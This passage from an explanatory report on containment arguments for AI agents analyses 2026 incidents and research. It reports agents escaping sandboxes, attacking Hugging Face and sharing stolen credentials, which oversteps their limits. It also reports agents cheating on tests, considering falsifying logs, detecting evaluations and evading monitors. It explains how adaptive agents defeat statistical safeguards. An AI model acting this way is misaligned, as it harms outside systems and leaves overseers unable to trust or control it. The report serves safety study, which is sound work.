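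The limits premise failed here because nothing checked what the agents sent through a channel that AISI had opened on purpose. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic, and it stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases this depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

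### Why 1 in 23,500 is not a bound

Six affected runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but that figure may be misleading if a containment argument uses it as the chance that an agent with a way out causes a breach.

The estimate is imprecise even for the tests it came from. If the runs were independent, six events would be consistent with a true rate between about 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 64,000. The runs were not fully independent, since four of the six events occurred in attempts at the same test.

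The count was also incomplete, because Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven affected runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that few similar incidents remain undetected in its records, but it can't show what a different model would do.

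The rate varies greatly with the environment. AISI's figure of ten runs in 122, about 1 in 12, is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's. The two organisations counted slightly different things, but that can't explain most of the gap. AISI's agents all had open internet access and a hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within bounds. Agents seem much more likely to go out of bounds when they are stuck.

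The rate also changes with the model. Of AISI's ten runs, one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and nine were among the 43 with Mythos 5, or about 1 in 5. When Anthropic simulated the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet.

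OpenAI's incident shows that a rate can greatly underestimate the number of attackers when agents share what they find. The tests launched tens of thousands of agents. At a rate of 1 in 23,500, even 90,000 agents would have produced about four attackers, but there were about 700.

### Safeguards that were switched off

The developers stress that these tests did not resemble their products. OpenAI's customers use its models with instructions to stay within bounds, filters for dangerous requests, and in some cases a second model that reviews risky actions. None of these safeguards applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

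After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same tasks. Using the instructions and scaffolding from ChatGPT could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. These measures are easy to apply, and their effect is so large that the incident is a poor guide to how often OpenAI's products would misbehave.

It is harder to say how much harm would have been avoided. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others to use, so seven attackers might still have done much of the damage. But with so few agents looking for a way out, the message board might never have become active.

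Anthropic tested its safeguards against the recorded incidents. The filters in one of its products would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July, and a separate check on dangerous actions would have blocked two of them. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to the same mistaken conclusion as the model, that the environment was simulated.

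These results are reassuring about products, but testing still needs containment. Developers will keep testing models without filters to learn what they can do. Those tests need the strongest containment because they are the riskiest stage, and they will have the fewest safeguards if developers wait until public release to apply them in full.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now requires outside testers to verify that configuration before every test. Testers should also first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task can be solved. The instructions must tell the model what it should not do, such as use the internet, instead of claiming that there is no internet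 access.

OpenAI removed the shared repository from the affected environment and moved risky work into virtual machines. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. AISI now requires a justification for giving agents internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

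The main remedies fit the four premises as follows:

| Premise | Remedy | Kind of claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary | No internet access by default, verified before each test (Anthropic) | Worst-case, if the check covers every route |
| Limits | A classifier that blocks escape attempts and ends the task (Anthropic) | Statistical |
| Limits | Responders pause the activity unless they can rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes (OpenAI) | Statistical |
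| Independence | Separate network controls around the sandbox and around the wider group of servers (OpenAI) | Worst-case for any single failure, if the controls share no common cause |
| Consequence | Limit in advance how far out-of-scope behaviour can go (AISI) | Worst-case, if the limit is enforceable |

The consequence premise got the least attention. Most of the changes make a breach rarer or shorter, and few reduce what an agent could do to other people's systems once it is online.

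### Two and a half hours

Another incident soon tested OpenAI's new arrangements. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) summarises the company's report. On 20 September, an agent in a training sandbox found a hole in the network filter and used it to consult a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the chatbot first answered, and an employee acknowledged it within another three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

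Detection had improved since the spring, when agents used the message board for weeks before anyone responded. But the fallback was still too slow. It took two and a half hours, five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for its most severe alerts, and the agents in July had spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 minutes. A stop mechanism needs regular tests. After the incident, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

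### What the outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood's investigation is the main outside check on OpenAI's account, but its scope was narrow. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July, which excludes both the earlier message boards in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes as out of scope, so the investigators did not check the hundredfold reduction.

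OpenAI supplied the data, which included about 1,300 transcripts and missed a small part of the agents' activity. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. It also says it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

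The findings about what the agents did are still strong, because they rest on the agents' own messages and reasoning. But the evidence on whether the new safeguards would stop a similar attack comes mostly from OpenAI. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and a wider range of transcripts.

### The incidents compared

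| Incident (2026) | Premise that failed | How it came to light | Delay before response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | All four | Security alerts, then a match with Hugging Face's findings | 23 days from the June alert to recognition; 9 days from the start of the intrusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version), January | Boundary | Anthropic's second search of transcripts, in August | About seven months |
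| Three other Claude models, from April | Boundary | Anthropic's first search, in July | About three months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini, May | Boundary | Google knew by July; a newspaper's enquiry led to disclosure | Up to about two months |
| Meta's Muse Spark, disclosed in August | Boundary | Meta confirmed it amid press reports | Unclear |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3, disclosed in August | Boundary | The tester reported it | Unclear |
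| AISI's tests, 25–28 July | Limits and consequence | General security monitoring | Three days to the alert, then one hour |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Boundary and limits | An automatic alert after 12 minutes | Two and a half hours from the alert |

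## Which assumptions fail when the agent adapts or deceives?

After OpenAI rebuilt its package repository in July 2026, its agents were back on the internet within two days. An ordinary bug would not have regained access, just as a bug that fills up a disk would not switch to another disk after engineers cut off its access.

Aviation and nuclear engineers developed most of their containment methods for faults, which are random with respect to the safeguards. An adaptive agent that is blocked tries another way, so its attempts concentrate where the safeguards are weakest.

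Suppose the check on the office-supplies agent's payments has a mistake that lets through one of a million possible bad payments. If the agent attempts 1,000 bad payments a year at random, one will get through every 1,000 years on average. An agent that tried a different payment after every refusal would need about 500,000 attempts on average, and one that could read the check's source code might need only one. The chance that a bad payment gets through therefore depends on how the agent chooses its payments, even when the mistake in the check is the same.

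If a worst-case claim is true, an agent gains nothing by searching for inputs that break containment. A statistical claim is an average over sampled inputs, and an agent that searches will produce a different mix of inputs, so the average may no longer apply.

If a worst-case claim might be false, an agent that can find flaws can make a breach much more likely. Say there is a 1% chance that a kernel has a flaw that lets programs escape, and that ordinary bugs would trigger such a flaw once in a million runs. Over 1,200 runs, the chance of a breach from bugs alone is about 0.0012%. If the agent can find and exploit any such flaw that exists, the chance is 1%. The company can no longer assume that a flaw would probably go untriggered, even though the agent has not made one more likely to exist.

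### Repeated and shared attempts

If each run of an agent has a probability p of getting out of its sandbox, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs gets out is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 1,000 and 1,200 runs, this is about 70%. On average, 1.2 runs get out.

If the runs happen one after another and each can copy what earlier runs found, every run after the first success also gets out. The chance of at least one breach is still 70%, but the average number of runs that get out rises from 1.2 to about 500.

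Something similar happened during the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part when one confirmed it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Participation then rose quickly to over 90%. Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Testing agents one at a time therefore gives weak evidence about what a group can do.

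Closing the channels between runs would bring the average back down from 500 to 1.2, but it would not lower the 70%. Copies of one model may also find the same route without communicating, because they tend to reason alike.

Per-attempt figures have the same weakness when the attackers are human. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes results from competitions in which people try to make models break their safety rules. In one set of results, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance of success, a participant who made the average number of attempts, about 1,260, would be almost certain to succeed at least once. But only 1,179 people had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, and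 the successful participants may also have found something that worked and reused it.

### The four premises under search

A proof of non-interference supports the boundary premise against any agent, because it covers every sequence of instructions. Testers' 3,000 failed attempts to find a way out support it only against similar attempts. An agent may also be able to change the boundary, for example by finding a password that opens a new route, as the PocketOS agent did. The worst-case claim must therefore cover both the access the agent starts with and everything it could obtain.

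The limits premise holds up well where a simple program enforces a simple limit, such as a spending cap, which works the same way against a confused agent and a determined one. A reviewer's 99% catch rate, however, depends on which bad actions the reviewer sees. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a retired monitor missed as few as 0.2% of harmful actions in standard tests by AISI, but up to 23% when the attempts were better prepared. If an agent made ten harmful attempts and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one would get past the monitor would be about 2% at the lower miss rate and 93% at the higher one.

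Independence suffers most. In the earlier example of monitors with shared hard cases, those cases made up 1% of harmful actions. An agent that has learned which cases are hard can choose them every time:

| Number of monitors | All miss, if cases come up at random | All miss, if the agent picks hard cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.125% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 0.008% | 0.8% |

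Two monitors do much better when no case is hard for both. An agent that picks a case that is hard for one monitor still has to get past the other, and about 0.25% of such cases get past both. That is still about 30 times the rate for cases that come up at random, but the improvement is a good reason to prefer a network monitor and a code reviewer to two code reviewers.

Even the worst-case version of the independence premise, that no single fault can disable both safeguards, may be too weak. It is enough in aviation because two separate faults rarely coincide, but an agent that gets past one safeguard can keep working until it gets past the next. The company needs the stronger claim that no series of actions available to the agent can disable both.

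An agent's search for ways to meet its goal can quickly expose a consequence premise that was false all along. The $10,000 cap on the agent's card never covered the ten-year contract. An agent that failed at random would rarely sign one, so the gap might go unnoticed for years. But an agent told to cut monthly costs has a reason to look for long contracts, because suppliers often charge less per month for them. The cautious estimate of the largest loss already allows for this, because it assumes that an attacker controls the agent completely.

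### When the complex safeguard always fails

Littlewood and Rushby's bound is the complex safeguard's probability of failure on demand, p, multiplied by the simple safeguard's probability of non-perfection, u. The panel of AI reviewers had a p of 1 in 1,000 and the spending check had a u of 1 in 100, so together they missed at most 1 in 100,000 harmful payments.

Suppose the agent learns to get past the panel every time. Then p is 1, and the bound becomes u, or 1 in 100, which is a thousand times weaker and depends on the spending check alone. The panel may still be worth keeping, because it would catch careless agents and honest mistakes, but it no longer tightens the worst-case bound.

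Any fault in the check is there before the agent starts, and the agent can't add one if a partition protects the check. A check without faults never fails. So if the chance of a fault is at most 1%, the chance that the check ever fails is also at most 1%, however many harmful payments the agent attempts. If the check instead failed at random on 1% of attempts, a thousand attempts would almost certainly get at least one payment through.

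Zhao and colleagues proposed "quasi-perfection", a property weaker than perfection that allows a very small failure rate. It may not protect against an agent that searches for failures. A check that fails on one in a million representative payments may be quasi-perfect, but an agent might find that one payment. If the agent can search, evidence about the check has to come from proof, review or a test of every possible case.

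Testing every case may be practical for a very small check, such as one that enforces a $10,000 spending cap. Counting in cents, there are about a million possible running totals and a million possible charges up to the cap. A computer testing 100 million pairs a second could get through all trillion in under three hours. A separate proof could cover charges above the cap and two charges that arrive at once.

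Two weaknesses remain. First, the full bound adds a term, C, for anything that could defeat both safeguards together. Its usual value, 1 in 100,000, comes from reactors, so it doesn't account for an agent that deliberately looks for such a failure. Second, the check covers only the harm described in its rule, so if the panel no longer stops anything, every other kind of harm gets through.

### Persistence without deception

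An adaptive agent is not necessarily deceptive. It may keep trying to finish its task, including in ways nobody authorised, without hiding anything.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* measures cheating in cybersecurity tests. It defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules, without implying an intent to deceive. Every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less, so AISI thinks the details of training matter a lot.

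In one test that was accidentally made impossible to solve, the model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded if the infrastructure had not been securely built. The boundary held against an agent that was actively looking for a way through, though one failed attempt can't prove that the boundary is sound.

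Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% with ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more under the stricter instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure, which is more worrying.

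The rate of cheating also depends on how hard it is to do the task honestly. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes experiments in which GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played chess and noughts and crosses against a computer. The models cheated less when they had a workable alternative, and more as that alternative became harder. These models are now old, but the finding fits the incidents of 2026, in which many of the agents that went furthest had been given tasks they could not solve.

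If an agent is persistent but not deceptive, developers can find out how far it will go by giving it impossible tasks in a secure environment. Easy tasks would make it look better behaved than it is.

### A rate for one model says little about another

Gray Swan also tests how often agents cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

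Some of the results are:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate on this list is nearly 80 times the lowest. Even among models from one developer, the rate varies about eightfold. If a company switched from the model with the lowest rate to the one with the highest, but kept the old rate in its containment argument, it would expect eight cheating runs in every 1,000 and could get 628.

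A low average can also include a scenario in which the model cheats often. Gray Swan averages over the 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. If the company's work resembled that scenario, 20% would be the better estimate.

The low rates still reduce the expected harm. But anyone who uses such a rate in a containment argument has to state which model it came from, and has to measure it again for each new model.

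### What deception does to the evidence

An agent deceives when it acts so that observers form a false belief about what it is doing. It might behave well only when it thinks someone is watching, or falsify the records of what it did. Deception doesn't affect worst-case claims about the boundary or the spending cap, because those claims don't depend on the agent's honesty. But it can undermine nearly everything a company learns by watching the agent.

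AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a report from May 2026, describes what oversight has to do: audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. Persistence and deception affect these tasks differently.

Tests as hard as the real work are still informative about a persistent agent, but they may not be about a deceptive one. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarises OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 trials without doing any harm, but recognises 90% of them as tests and would behave well in those however it behaves in ordinary use. Only the other 300 are evidence about ordinary use, so the 3/n rule supports a failure rate below 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000. If the agent recognised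 every trial, the tests would provide no evidence about what it does when it believes nobody is checking.

More realistic tests would help, since inconsistent data and tool responses can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. But the company can't easily know how many of its trials the agent recognised as tests.

A model can notice a test without exploiting it. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings up to December 2025, reports that models could underperform on purpose when told to, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. But AISI's tests a year later found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

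A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch a persistent agent if the agent writes down its plan, but the agent may not write it down. In AISI's cheating study, models often cheated without writing about it in their reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. A deceptive agent might also leave the plan out on purpose.

Human reviewers are vulnerable to an agent that keeps asking. A deceptive agent can also influence what the reviewer sees. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw only a short description approved more than twice as many harmful requests as those with the best design, so letting the agent write the description loses most of the benefit of a good design. The facts on the reviewer's screen should come from the payment system or the file server rather than from the agent.

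Asking the agent what it did is not a reliable way to find out. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may have been misunderstanding, which is hard to tell apart from deception and would make the answers no more useful.

### Records the agent can't change

METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its transcripts of the Hugging Face attack clearly considered altering the record of their actions. In every case METR saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automatic scoring program, and none of the agents mentioned fooling people.

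Falsifying a record to fool a scoring program is a narrower kind of deception than hiding from human supervisors, but an investigator who reads that record gets the same false account.

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by METR, Rein (2026) points out that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour. The recent incidents were much easier to notice because they left a lot of evidence in logs and written reasoning. Rein recommends treating everything an agent produces, including its transcripts, as untrusted input, and protecting the systems that record and display it as critical security infrastructure.

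The claim that agents rarely falsify their logs is statistical, and a new model could make it false. A company can instead claim that the agent has no way to write to the log. This is a worst-case claim about a boundary, and the company can support it in the same way as any other. For example, a separate machine could record all the network traffic that leaves the sandbox and accept no commands from inside. The agent couldn't change this record, although the record wouldn't show why the agent did something.

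### Models are getting harder to monitor

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could manage only six-minute problems. The times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may not be typical of other work. But a monitor has less reasoning to read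 when a model can do more without writing it down.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

AISI also tested a monitor that saw only the models' actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the result better indicates what the model can do than what customers should expect.

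OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that scaling models up will make them harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It found that as models get better at predicting text, the main aim of the first stage of training, they also get better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Later training can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect.

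Monitors catch a lot today, but their miss rates go out of date, which is a problem for containment arguments. A company that measured its monitor's miss rate on last year's agent should expect a higher rate on this year's.

### Can a powerful AI be confined at all?

Philosophers and computer scientists were asking a more extreme version of this question long before AI agents were common. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how people might control an AI far more intelligent than they are. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, summarise his methods for limiting what such a system can do:

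- boxing, which restricts its physical contact with the world and the information that goes in and out;
- incentives, which make it depend on rewards that people control;
- stunting, which gives it poor hardware or data;
- tripwires, which shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

Boxing corresponds to the boundary premise and tripwires to the limits premise. Stunting makes the agent worse at searching. But incentives work only if the agent wants the reward and trusts people to deliver it, so they can't support a claim that must hold whatever the agent does.

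Bostrom doubted that any of these would be enough. A completely isolated AI would be useless, and he argued that even a minimal communication channel could not be guaranteed safe. A containment argument is less ambitious, because it allows for some harm and only has to show that the harm is limited.

Alfonseca and colleagues went further and argued in a 2021 journal paper that containment is impossible in principle. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

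Suppose someone had a program, Harm(R, D), that always correctly answers whether running program R on input D will harm people. The proof shows that this leads to a contradiction:

1. Take any program T and input I. Running T on its own harms nobody, because it is isolated from the outside world.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
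4. Harm could therefore tell us whether T stops, for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

The researchers then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program. They define containment as stopping the machine whenever it would harm people and letting it act otherwise. That requires a program like Harm, so they conclude that nobody can guarantee containment.

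The proof is correct, but it applies only to a guard that must classify every possible program without ever allowing a harmful one or blocking a harmless one. It does not rule out a particular boundary that sometimes blocks harmless actions. For example, the card issuer declines every charge above the cap, including some that would have benefited the company, without having to predict what the agent would do next.

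Enforcing a boundary also doesn't require predicting what a program will do. The proofs for seL4 show that the kernel keeps programs apart, whatever those programs do. The proofs cover one kernel of about 10,000 lines rather than every program that might run on it. A timer can stop a program that would otherwise run forever.

The proof even relies on a boundary, because its first step assumes that an isolated program can't harm anyone. According to the paper, a harm-checking program would also have to simulate the AI in isolation. If isolation never worked, the proof would need a different first step.

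The theorem does rule out an automatic check that accepts every harmless program an agent might write and rejects every harmful one. A company that releases code written by an agent therefore has to reject some harmless code, accept some harmful code, or limit what any of the code can reach.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They note that engineers can already prove properties of restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but object that a superintelligence would need the state of the world as its input to help with problems like epidemics and poverty, so the restrictions would make it useless. Verifying the guard instead of the AI avoids much of this objection, but not all of it. If an AI's advice shapes a country's response to an epidemic, the advice is a permitted channel, and nobody knows how to bound the harm it could do. This is a problem with the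 consequence premise and has little to do with computability theory.

### Engineering against an intelligent attacker

Today's agents are not superintelligent, and a containment argument can use their limits. In AISI's sandbox tests, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The agents at OpenAI spent days trying to erase earlier entries from their transcripts, and METR saw no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July. But claims about these limits are statistical and concern particular models, and the limits may not last long.

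Physical separation holds up better against an agent that adapts or deceives. An agent can't send data out of a system that has no network connection, and it can't move money that the bank releases only to a director in person. People then become the channel, because they have to carry results out of the isolated system and decide when the director goes to the bank, and an agent might mislead them. But a few people making rare, slow decisions are easier to protect than an open internet connection.

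Verifying a small software core gives a similar advantage. However long an agent searches the core, it has to look for a flaw in the proof's assumptions, which the designers can check first.

Security engineers have long assumed that an intelligent opponent will look for the weak point, which is why Lampson worried in 1973 about programs that leak data through the amount on a bill. They often measure a safeguard by the effort needed to defeat it rather than by how often it fails. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, reports that the institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation's, although every system still had some weakness.

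Measuring the effort needed to defeat a safeguard is useful if someone will respond before the agent succeeds. A safeguard that holds for five hours is enough if responders reliably stop the agent within 30 minutes of its first attempt. But if 100 agents shared the work evenly, they could defeat the same safeguard in three minutes, so the company would have to measure the effort for the whole group.

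Many industrial plants have a safety instrumented system, a separate computer that monitors measurements such as pressure and temperature and puts the plant into a safe state if they leave their limits. It does roughly the same job as the switch and trusted controller in the simplex architecture. In 2017, industrial engineers got a warning that intelligent attackers could target these systems. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes malware, also called Triton, that was built to replace the logic in Schneider Electric's Triconex safety system. Attackers used it against at least one target in the Middle East.

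A random fault in the plant would not have affected the safety system's program, but the attackers targeted that system, and their malware could replace the program. The system's measured probability of failure on demand would have been little use in predicting the result of the attack, because it describes the program the engineers installed.

Accounts differ on how the attack worked. A month after finding the malware, Dragos wrote that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* says it exploited vulnerabilities in Triconex. In both accounts, the attackers could change a safeguard the plant depended on for safety.

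According to Cisco, more than 15,000 sites used Triconex safety systems, and the malware reportedly targeted only one. Because the attackers chose their target, the risk to that plant was far higher than the 1 in 15,000 an operator would estimate by treating the attack as a random fault. The plant's operators could have lowered the risk by making it impossible to change the safety system's program from the plant's network.

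## What do developers' safety cases for AI agents rest on?

A company that uses an AI agent can set a spending limit on the agent's payment card, but the developer of the underlying model has to argue that the model is safe before knowing who will use it or for what. Developers therefore base their arguments mostly on what the model is unable to do and how it tends to behave. They use containment arguments mainly for the agents they run on their own computers.

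### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds:

| Argument | Central claim | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | It fails test tasks that stand in for the real thing |
| Control | The model could not cause one with the safeguards in place | Testers playing the attacker fail to get past the safeguards |
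| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but will not | It behaves well in a wide range of tests |
| Deference | AI advisers say the model is safe | The advisers are trustworthy and judge at least as well as people |

A control argument is a containment argument. Its testers assume that some models and users will do their best to cause a catastrophe, and check whether the safeguards stop them. An inability argument doesn't rely on the model's good behaviour either, but it includes no safeguards, so there is no backup if the tests underestimated what the model can do. The other two arguments depend on an AI system behaving correctly, which containment arguments try not to do.

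Even these control arguments rest largely on statistical claims. The developer has to argue that the testers are about as good at finding ways past the controls as the model and its users are.

Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example safety arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful models. None got full marks on all three. The monitoring argument and one that relies on models writing out their reasoning were among the best, but AISI's December 2026 findings on how hard recent models are to monitor have weakened both.

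### Why a bound based on inability expires

To argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, testers first list the ways an unrestricted model could cause one. They then design proxy tasks that a model must be able to do to carry out those plans. The developer also trains the model on these tasks, since a model that fails at first might succeed with practice. Finally, the developer has to argue that better scaffolding won't make the model much more dangerous.

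Suppose a harmful plan would take a skilled person 40 hours, and the best model can manage five-hour tasks. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, they will be able to manage the plan in a year. An assessment that took six months to write would report an eightfold margin, but by then the newest model could manage 14-hour tasks and the margin would be less than threefold. By contrast, a $10,000 spending cap on an agent's payment card doesn't change when the company upgrades the agent.

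A low success rate can also look like inability. A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all 100 trials of a test, but it would succeed about ten times in 1,000 attempts once in use.

The main conclusion of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) depends on a limit of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR then judged whether the companies' own agents might try to start a "rogue deployment", and whether they would succeed. In a rogue deployment, agents keep running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

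METR expected the second half of that conclusion to weaken substantially within months. Four months after the assessment period ended, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They were taking a test with most safeguards off, so the attack doesn't show that they could have sustained a hidden deployment at a company that was looking for one. But OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents were responsible.

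METR has also twice reviewed Anthropic's claims about models that automate research and development. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August report. METR agreed that the risk from the models as of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. This means the models were probably not yet dangerous, but nobody could still be confident that they were far from it.

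### Three pillars that did not hold

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe as very low, but not fully negligible. Such actions include tampering with safety experiments and stealing the model's own weights, the numbers that training produces.

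The team had first planned a different argument, as Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explains. It would have had three largely independent pillars: the model is not capable of catastrophic sabotage, it doesn't intend any, and people would notice and intervene if it tried. None of them was strong enough:

- Without monitoring, models could already do a decent amount of harm, so the capability pillar was dubious.
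- Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out rare failures in which something in the context throws a model off its normal character.
- No leading developer had all the infrastructure for a compelling control argument, partly because of trade-offs with privacy and response time.

The pillars were also probably less independent than the plan assumed. Hidden abilities would weaken all three, because a model that had them could do more harm, recognise more tests and get past more monitors. If each pillar had a 10% chance of being wrong and the three were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in 1,000. A 5% chance that the model had hidden abilities that defeated all three would raise this to at least 1 in 20.

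Rare failures are hard to exclude by testing, as in aviation, because a feasible number of tests may be too small to reveal them. Suppose a model turns harmful in one conversation in a million. A test of 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing the problem. If the model then serves ten million conversations a day, about ten of them will be harmful. The damage depends on what the model can reach in those conversations, so a developer that can't exclude rare failures needs containment to limit their effects.

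The team defended a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. It listed nine pathways to catastrophe and wrote a couple of pages on why the risk from each was low. Most of the work was talking to hundreds of people to find out who would see strange behaviour, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond. One good result of the exercise was finding a common cause, a file-permissions issue that nobody had been tracking and that was critical to two or three of the pathways.

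A list of pathways covers only the failures that somebody thought of. Bowman's team refined its list until it felt reasonably confident that ruling out the nine pathways would rule out sabotage more broadly. A containment argument depends less on foreseeing each failure, because a limit on what an agent can reach also applies to pathways missing from the list.

### What "low" means

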